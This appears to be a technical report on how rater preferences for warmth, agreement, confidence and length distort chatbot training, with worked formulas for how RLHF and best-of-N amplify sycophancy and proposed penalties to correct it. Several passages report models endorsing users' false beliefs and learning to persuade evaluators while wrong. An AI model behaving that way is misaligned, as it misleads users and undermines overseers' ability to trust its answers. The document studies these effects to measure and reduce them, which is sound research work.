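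But onlookers' votes partly depend on the asker's choice. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016), a study of 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although its text was presumably the same. In Lee and colleagues' model, accepted answers got 95% more votes than others. Some of that gap must reflect quality, but if acceptance caused all of it, rudeness that cut an answer's chance of acceptance from 50% to 30% would reduce its expected votes by 13%, even if no onlooker minded the rudeness. The model's near-zero penalty for onlookers leaves out this effect because the model compares answers with the same acceptance status. A developer could avoid most of the problem by counting only the votes cast before acceptance.

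Onlookers have biases too. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared votes on non-technical Stack Exchange sites with choices in an experiment that put answers in an arbitrary order. When only a few answers were visible, each position received almost the same share of votes on the sites as of choices in the experiment. The paper concludes that position usually matters more than quality. Shifting weight from askers to onlookers may therefore replace a bias towards polite answers with one towards answers at the top of the page.

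The asker's choice also contains information that votes lack. An asker can run the suggested code and see whether it fixes the problem, while most onlookers can judge only whether it looks right, so when the two disagree, the asker is sometimes correct. But *The Myopia of Crowds* gives some reason to trust askers less, since they appeared to rely more than voters on shortcuts such as an answer's length and position. Lee and colleagues also estimated that 100 extra words helped an answer far more with askers than with onlookers.

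Private chats have no onlookers, so a company has to hire raters and get permission to show them the conversation. These raters are useful for checking facts, especially if they have time to look things up and the user did not, but less useful for judging whether the reply met the user's need. A company could ask raters whether a reply is correct, ask users whether it helped, and keep the two ratings separate. Averaging them into one label can make a reply that pleased but misinformed the user look the same as one that was correct but unwelcome.

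## Tone against correctness in side-by-side comparisons

A rater choosing between two replies may pick one because it agrees with the user, sounds more confident, is friendlier or is longer, rather than because it is more correct. Evidence about one of these preferences isn't evidence about the others, since a rater who dislikes hedging may also dislike flattery.

Most of the evidence comes from comparisons collected for other purposes. Researchers label features of the replies and check which ones correlate with winning. This shows what a reward model could learn from the data, but not what the raters cared about, since friendly replies might win only because better chatbots write them. Experiments that change one feature and keep the rest fixed are rarer. For courtesy, the cleanest is still the rewording experiment by Isley and colleagues.

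### Agreement with the user

The best-known analysis is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this rule:

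P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ (phi) is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α (alpha) is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The rule predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. A 56% chance corresponds to a weight of 0.24, a fifth of the 1.2 used for warmth in the leap-year example. The real weights may be larger, because GPT-4's mistakes add noise to the feature labels and the fitting method shrinks every weight towards zero.

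Matching a user's beliefs isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The model's judgments matched people's about 92% of the time. The researchers applied the model to HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

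| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These results are in the same direction as the 2023 finding, but the effect is modest and depends on the dataset.

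Part of this preference is probably a preference for correct replies. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a reply that disagreed with such a claim would usually have been wrong. Mistaken claims about morals or relationships are a better test. For those claims, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment annotators also preferred the less agreeable reply, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves.

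Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its large gap fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement with their own false beliefs. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, chatbots and instructions to raters, any of which could affect the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that as the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Developers therefore can't assume that raters become more careful when the stakes are higher.

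The chatbot experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* allows a firmer conclusion about cause because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot. All the versions used the same model with different instructions. In a separate test where a user kept arguing for wrong answers, 81.9% of the "objective" version's final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic.

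Yet people who discussed policy questions with the objective version reported less satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and less trust (3.73 against 4.26) than those who used the ordinary one. The policy questions had no agreed answer, so participants were not knowingly choosing errors. Each person also used only one version, and the versions differed in both tone and willingness to agree.

Sycophancy in a finished chatbot may not come mainly from a preference for agreement in the ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests of sycophancy to compare three open models before and after training on preferences. Scores rose in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already nearly as sycophantic after the previous stage, in which they learned from example answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages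 in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely dropped a stated answer when challenged before they had either kind of training, but every later version did. Those later versions include some trained only on example answers, so this finding doesn't isolate ratings as the cause either.

### When a correction beats a persuasive error

Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tested directly whether people choose correct replies over agreeable ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. One reply corrected the user and explained the mistake. The other agreed with the user. To make this reply as convincing as they could, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

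Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correct reply, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 had rated more likely to be true. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. The test measured whether onlookers can tell a good argument from a persuasive bad one. It probably overstates how often they would fail with ordinary replies, because the wrong replies it used were the best of 4,096 attempts.

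The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, and even on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply won only 45% of the time.

In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval from human evaluators rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not improve the model's explanations, which were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. When trained on the usual, imperfect reward instead, the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

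Both experiments suggest that raters reward correctness when they can recognise it. A developer who finds that raters favour correct replies on easy questions therefore can't assume they also do so on hard ones, where raters may be able to judge only how convincing the explanation is.

### Confident wording and missed errors

A confident tone can raise a rating because raters like it or because it stops them from noticing mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for both effects in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, which asked for an authoritative and persuasive style, a cautious and uncertain style, complex language, or simple language.

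The experiment covered 1,500 replies. One group of crowdworkers scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the replies were. Changing the instructions could also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Cautious replies were often shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Complex language didn't have this effect; the crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex replies as in others.

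Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores (0.68), although better replies may simply seem more assertive. When the researchers varied the instructions, the assertive style raised scores only slightly, while the cautious style produced the lowest-rated replies of all. Raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like confidence, but the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters mark refusals down heavily. Refusals don't affect the finding about missed errors, because the researchers excluded them from that analysis.

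Existing comparisons suggest the same. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the replies raters rejected than in those they chose. The raters therefore showed no preference for expressions of certainty, but they did show a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Evans and colleagues found a similar imbalance among readers of the *New York Times*. Neither result is experimental, and the chatbot raters may have been rejecting poor answers rather than hedging, because a chatbot may hedge most when its answer is poor.

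The bias against hedging persists in recent reward models, whose preferences come at least partly from data like this. All the models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred a wrong answer stated directly over a wrong answer with a hedge. This suggests that the bias is probably still in the data, though it doesn't prove that today's raters behave like those of 2023.

A company can adapt the experiment by Hosking and colleagues to measure how tone affects its own raters' ability to catch errors. It would plant the same known errors in confident and hedged versions of a reply, then count how many the raters catch. Suppose they catch 45 of 100 errors in the confident versions and 60 of 100 in the hedged ones. If raters then report 9 errors in a batch of real confident replies and 9 in a batch of hedged ones, the best estimate is 9/0.45 = 20 errors in the confident batch and 9/0.6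 = 15 in the hedged batch. This method corrects the error rate for a group of replies, but it can't identify the errors that raters missed.

### How public leaderboards adjust for style

The largest body of current comparisons comes from leaderboards, where users vote between replies from two anonymous chatbots. Since 2024, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now called Arena) has offered rankings adjusted for style. The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out, adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry rule:

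P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β (beta) is a chatbot's strength and each γ (gamma) is the effect of one style feature. Each z starts as the difference between the two replies' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values. If the feature is length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), replies of 500 and 520 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02. Replies of 20 and 40 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, because 20 tokens make a much bigger difference to a short reply. The method then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

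*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and five levels of sentiment. A Google model sorted each chatbot's replies by tone, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic). The coefficients below come from the versions with the most features.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
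| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length has the largest effect in both years. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time, since sigmoid(0.249) = 0.56. Suppose chatbot B beats chatbot A in 55% of votes and its replies are typically longer by that amount. A 55% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.20. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves −0.05, so B would win 49% of votes at equal length.

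Adjustments of this size can move a chatbot many places in the ranking when many have similar scores. After LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The effect of cheerfulness is harder to interpret. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which seems high for such small coefficients, but this raw figure also includes the effects of whatever goes with a cheerful tone, such as longer replies or stronger chatbots. When Chen and colleagues stopped adjusting for length and formatting, the coefficient for very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, which suggests that cheerful replies won partly because of their length and layout. Cheerfulness itself therefore probably adds much less than the raw 14-point advantage.

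Voters sometimes prefer a negative tone. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers attribute this to prompts such as requests for a "roast", where a polite reply disappoints a user who wants insults.

Chen and colleagues wrote that sentiment control would soon come to all categories of the leaderboard, but it doesn't seem to have become part of the standard adjustment. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site has logged all updates to its method since July 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry up to late October 2026 that adds sentiment control.

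Arena has recorded other corrections. In May 2026, it began to count comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single chatbot. Voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and replies from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. The second bias could affect any company that asks for a comparison mid-conversation.

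A rival leaderboard gives similar results for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that users of a chat application made during their conversations. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Users could also declare a tie.) Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

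Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, but not for tone, though it says tone can sway users. So a chatbot could still move up either leaderboard by sounding more cheerful.

These adjustments have a more basic weakness because they rely on observational votes. A reply that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more accurate, so adjusting for length can take away credit it deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomised trials of length and formatting. The coefficients also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted scores for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. Developers can use Arena's published ranking code to adjust their own comparisons, but they should estimate new coefficients rather than reuse those in the table.

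### Asking about facts and manner separately

A single side-by-side choice mixes correctness with tone, so a company could ask about them separately. Hosking and colleagues' results show that this is worth doing but isn't enough.

In the first experiment, crowdworkers gave 900 replies an overall score, and other crowdworkers marked ten types of error in the same replies. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on overall scores would penalize them only weakly. If a company asks raters a separate question about facts, it can decide how heavily to penalize factual errors.

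In the leap-year example, where raters gave correctness a weight of 1.0 and warmth a weight of 1.2, the warm wrong reply beat the curt correct one 55% of the time. If the company took correctness from the separate question and gave it a weight of 3, the warm wrong reply would win sigmoid(1.2 − 3) = 14% of the time. This works only if the answers to the separate question are accurate.

To test that, the researchers showed some replies next to the wrong prompt. The prompt shouldn't affect whether a reply is factually correct, and the researchers had told the crowdworkers to judge facts in absolute terms, but the crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the mismatched replies. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it influences their answers to specific questions. Different people gave the overall scores, so dividing the questions between two groups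 doesn't solve the problem.

Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as a partial remedy. A company could go further and hide a reply's tone from fact-checkers by giving them a plainly worded list of the reply's claims. The list must keep any hedge that changes the meaning, since "this drug may cause drowsiness" and "this drug causes drowsiness" are different claims.

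### Checking, expertise and hindsight

Checking facts takes more effort than noticing a refusal, and raters disagree more about factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers in that experiment scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Raters who have to work quickly, or who can't look anything up, are more likely to judge a reply by how it sounds.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues did not give raters internet access because they wanted to imitate people judging subjects in which they aren't experts. Their results for hard misconceptions therefore apply to raters who must rely on their own knowledge, and raters with time and a search engine should do better. For code, a company can run tests instead of relying on human ratings.

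Adding more raters of the same kind is a less reliable remedy. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct reply. A majority of five will then be right 68% of the time. But if a persuasive error lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the raters share, so it improves accuracy on easy questions but reduces it on hard ones.

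Expert raters can change this tendency, provided they know the subject. General education isn't enough, since 88.6% of the users on Scale AI's leaderboard had a college degree and they still favoured longer replies and richer formatting overall. The closest these experiments come to an expert comparison is a set of labels that Hosking and colleagues made themselves, which identified more factual errors than the crowdworkers had found. They put "expert" in quotation marks and knew what they were testing, so their labels show that careful checking finds more errors, but not how much a hired specialist would add.

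Experts cost more than crowdworkers, so it makes sense to save them for the comparisons where tone can do the most harm. In these pairs, a confident or agreeable reply contradicts a hedged or unwelcome one, and an ordinary rater can't tell which is right. A company could find them by asking two raters to explain their choices and sending experts the pairs for which neither rater cites a checkable fact.

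Another approach is to collect the rating after the user knows how things turned out. Someone who asks whether a train runs on Sundays can judge a reply's tone at once, but learns whether it was correct only at the station. The ratings of Claude described earlier give some evidence that hindsight affects ratings, since the share of thumbs-up was below average where users had come to regret acting on its advice. Those users may have discussed different topics from the rest, which could also explain the lower share.

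Hindsight ratings also have problems. Many users won't come back to give one, and those with a grievance may be the most likely to do so. Sound advice can turn out badly by chance, as when a well-chosen investment loses money. And users never discover some mistakes, so someone who repeats a false claim about leap years may go on thinking the chatbot was right. A company that collects both an immediate and a later rating of the same reply can at least see where the two differ. Replies that pleased people at first but disappointed them later are good candidates for an expert to check.

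## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

The preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is modest, but a chatbot trained on such ratings can agree with users far more often than its base policy did. This is because training shifts probability towards whichever responses score higher, and shifts it further as the company optimizes harder, instead of matching the raters' percentages.

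Shapira and colleagues worked out when training enlarges a bias toward replies that agree with a user's false belief. The same mathematics applies to warmth, or to any other feature of a reply that correlates with reward.

### From reward to probability

In their analysis, the company trains the chatbot to maximize:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the trained chatbot writes. It is zero if training changes nothing. Here β is the strength of optimization, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

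Imagine moving a sliver of probability from reply B to reply A. The average reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty changes in proportion to the difference between log(new/old) for A and log(new/old) for B, divided by β. At the best policy the two effects cancel for every pair of replies, since otherwise a further move would help. That means log(new/old) equals β times the reward, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Undoing the logarithm gives:

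new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βr)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now sort the replies into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. If every agreeing reply earns one reward and every correcting reply earns another, the rule becomes:

new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this is a reward gap of 0.5, since sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. If the base policy agrees in 20% of its replies, its odds of agreeing are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After training with β = 2, the odds are 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68, so the policy agrees in 40% of its replies. With β = 5, the odds are 0.25 × e^2.5 = 3.05, and it agrees in 75%.

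When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the share has a simpler form:

change ≈ β × covariance of agreement and reward = β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the base policy's share of agreeing replies, and the covariance measures how much agreement and reward vary together across its replies. The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of the other replies. In the example, the covariance is p(1 − p) × gap = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the share initially rises at a rate of 8 percentage points per unit of β.

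| β | Share of agreeing replies, simple estimate | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 29% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |

The simple estimate is too low because p(1 − p) grows as the share approaches a half. Training therefore shifts a chatbot most easily when it is about equally likely to agree or correct, and Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the base policy strongly favors one answer. But if the optimization is strong, the policy has to favor that answer very heavily for this to hold. At β = 5, the same reward gap raises a share of 1% to 11%.

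It also helps to compare the chatbot with its raters. If the base policy wrote both kinds of reply equally often, β = 1 would produce agreement 62% of the time, the same as the raters' preference. At β = 5 it would be 92%. (These values of β assume rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.)

### When rater bias produces a reward gap

The reward gap comes from what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Their measure of rater bias is:

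B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

B is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. The average gives more weight to replies that the base policy writes more often. If P is 62% for every pair of replies, B is 0.49. When the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters exactly and the company has unlimited data, the reward gap equals B. A positive B then means that gentle optimization will make the chatbot agree more.

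A rater who tends to side with the user produces a positive B for opposite beliefs, such as when one user overstates a risk and another understates it. Balancing a dataset between the two beliefs therefore won't remove the bias.

Counting wins can also give the wrong sign for B. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the agreeing reply is very bad. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, because the logarithm gives lopsided defeats a lot of weight. The average reward is therefore higher for correction.

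Companies optimize too strongly for that to be reassuring. With these rewards and a base share of 20%, the share of agreeing replies rises to 25% at β = 1, because the model quickly stops producing the terrible replies and the agreeing replies that remain score better than the corrections. B predicts the direction of the first small step of training, but the overall change may go the other way.

Real raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average prediction error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, B is 0.5 and ε is 0.03, the gap is at least about 0.17. If ε is 0.05 instead, the bound no longer guarantees a positive gap. They also construct a set of inconsistent preferences for which B is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

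### Why a few high-scoring replies matter

Rewards vary within each group, so the exact rule uses averages of exp(βr):

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average exp(βr) of agreeing replies) / (average exp(βr) of correcting replies)

As β grows, the highest rewards dominate these averages. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing replies, 95% get 0, but 5% are unusually persuasive and get 3. The average reward for agreeing is then only 0.15, well below the average for correcting. The base policy again agrees 20% of the time, so 1% of all its replies are persuasive agreeing ones.

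| β | Share of agreeing replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 83% |

Gentle optimization reduces agreement, but stronger optimization raises it above its starting level. Nearly all of the 83% are the persuasive replies that began as 1%. Stronger optimization can also favor corrections. In the researchers' own example, a few excellent corrections eventually overtake agreeing replies that do better on average.

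A company can also optimize for reward without further training, by having the chatbot write N replies and showing the user the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-N, is even more selective. With 16 replies, one at the 99th percentile of reward becomes about 14 times as likely to appear, while one at the median is almost never shown. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so if every agreeing reply scored just above every correction, even by 0.01, choosing the best of 16 would raise agreement from 20% to 97%.

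### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

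Replies that agreed with the user had a higher average score than accurate ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. On the remaining prompts, accurate replies scored higher on average.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different chatbot. As N rose, the chatbot agreed more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less often on the others. Some match was likely because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. Still, the test shows that a reward gap measured on one model's replies can predict how best-of-N changes another's. The chatbot also agreed more often after it was trained with reinforcement learning.

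Tone confounds the first test. The instruction to support the user may have made replies warmer and more confident, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for sentiment or length. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect a preference for encouragement. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The 30–40% figure doesn't show whether training will raise agreement overall. Suppose the base share is 20% on every prompt, and the reward gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. At β = 1, average agreement falls to 19%. At β = 5, it rises to 28%, because agreement can rise by up to 80 points on the first group but fall by at most 20 on the second.

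The theory also assumes that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that the policy reaches the exact optimum. Actual training meets neither condition, and a reward model that has seen few corrections may score them almost arbitrarily. The formulas are therefore better for predicting the direction in which a reward changes the policy's behavior than the size of the change.

### The smallest correction

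Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that keeps as much as possible of what the chatbot learned from ratings. Consider every policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. Of these, they choose the one closest to the policy that standard training would have produced, again measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is only one such policy and that the company can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of each reply that endorses a false belief:

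λ = (1/β) × log(average exp(βr) of agreeing replies / average exp(βr) of correcting replies)

If this is negative, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. In the first example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap. In the example with persuasive replies, λ is zero at β = 1, 0.53 at β = 2 and 1.0 at β = 3, so a company that optimizes harder has to recalculate λ.

The correction limits how often the chatbot agrees, but it doesn't change which agreeing replies training favors. It lowers the score of every agreeing reply to a prompt by the same amount, so the higher-scoring ones still displace the rest. At β = 3 in the example, agreement returns to 20%, but almost all of it now takes the persuasive form. The chatbot would endorse false beliefs as often as before training, but more convincingly.

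To apply the penalty, a company needs to know whether a prompt implies a false belief, whether a reply endorses it, and how the rewards of both kinds of reply are distributed under the base policy. It can estimate those distributions by sampling replies, but rare replies are harder to capture. A sample of 100 replies would miss the persuasive 1% about 37% of the time. Working out λ for each prompt would take a lot of work, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which holds agreement down on average but not on every prompt.

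Agreement is harder to detect, because a user may never state the belief outright, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?", and a reply can accept the premise without saying so. Another language model or a small classifier could judge whether a reply agrees, but either will make mistakes, and optimization then favours replies that exploit them, such as endorsements too subtle to detect. Checking that the belief is false also matters, because penalizing all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict users who are right.

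Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their correction. The closest test is in Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score from the reward. The chatbot commented on 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked each one, and best-of-N selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. The selected comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N rose with the ordinary reward, but less closely with the penalty.

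This shows that a penalty can work, at least under best-of-N, but not that it does so with the least loss in other qualities. Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's strength by comparing how much the two scores varied, rather than by the formula for λ, and left that trade-off to future work.

The correction's goal is also limited. It stops training from adding sycophancy, but leaves whatever the base policy already had.

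### Does this kind of training raise sycophancy at all?

That limit could matter more than the amplification, since most of the sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues tested was there before preference training. In one of their tests, a user describes their views and asks which of two positions the chatbot supports. Preference training raised agreement with the user by 2.2 percentage points in OLMo 3, an open model. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check, raised it by 11.7 points, so something other than human ratings can evidently make a chatbot more agreeable.

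Ratings may still have had an indirect influence. Before preference training, these models learned from example data, much of it written by other chatbots that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence. As a preliminary check, they scored the Reddit comments in SHP with an internal measure of sycophancy, and the comments scored lower than both the example data and the preference data.

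Studies also disagree because they measure different behaviours. Yao and colleagues compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Even models with no training as assistants moved towards the claimed answer, and they generally moved more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. By contrast, dropping an answer after a user objected mostly appeared with later training. In one family of models, the version trained only on example answers gave in most often, and preference training then reduced the problem. In another, models gave in more after every stage. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models generally give in much less before they are trained as assistants, but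 this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

How often an answer changes is also an imperfect measure of influence. Yao and colleagues found that a finished model may change its answer less often even though the user's claim carries as much weight, because later training makes models hold their answers more firmly.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that biased labels are to blame. When a user objected to a correct answer, OLMo 3 dropped it 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, and 32% of the time after. For the same stage of the same model, Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on a test of giving way to objections. The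 objections in their test grew steadily more forceful and included citations, and the model already gave way about 60% of the time before DPO, which may have left less room for an increase.

Preference training amplified sycophancy in this case, but the labels don't seem to have favoured it. The preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

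Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the replies. In half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small one wrote every rejected reply, with no rater involved. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels cut that rate to 0.6%. DPO seems to have taught OLMo 3 to resemble the large model in general, including how it handles objections, even though only 4% of the data contained more than one turn. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs didn't reduce the effect.

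This finding does not contradict Shapira and colleagues' claim that training can amplify whatever the learned reward favours, but it weakens their claim that the reward comes from raters' choices between agreement and correction. The same could happen with human ratings. If raters prefer a larger model's replies because they are better written, and that model also gives in more easily, the chatbot could learn both to write better and to give in, even though an audit of the labels would find no preference for agreement.

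Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports mixed effects from the reward model used for Claude 2. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion. The researchers also told a chatbot to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies. This reduced sycophancy, but on the most plausible misconceptions the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

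*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports larger reductions. Training aimed at sycophancy lowered the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. The rate also fell roughly tenfold from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B. Both Llama models started from the same base weights, so the improvement came from later training, but the comparison can't show which part of that training was responsible.

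## Testing and correcting a reward model for tone

Before training a chatbot on a reward model's scores, a developer should measure how strongly the model favours warmth, because training can enlarge a small bias. This requires questions with known answers but no new ratings.

### The four-version test

Start with a few hundred questions and write four answers to each: correct and curt, correct and warm, wrong and curt, and wrong and warm. The warm versions should add courtesy without adding facts, hedges or much length. Then have the reward model score all four. Suppose the average scores are these:

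| | Curt | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.4 |

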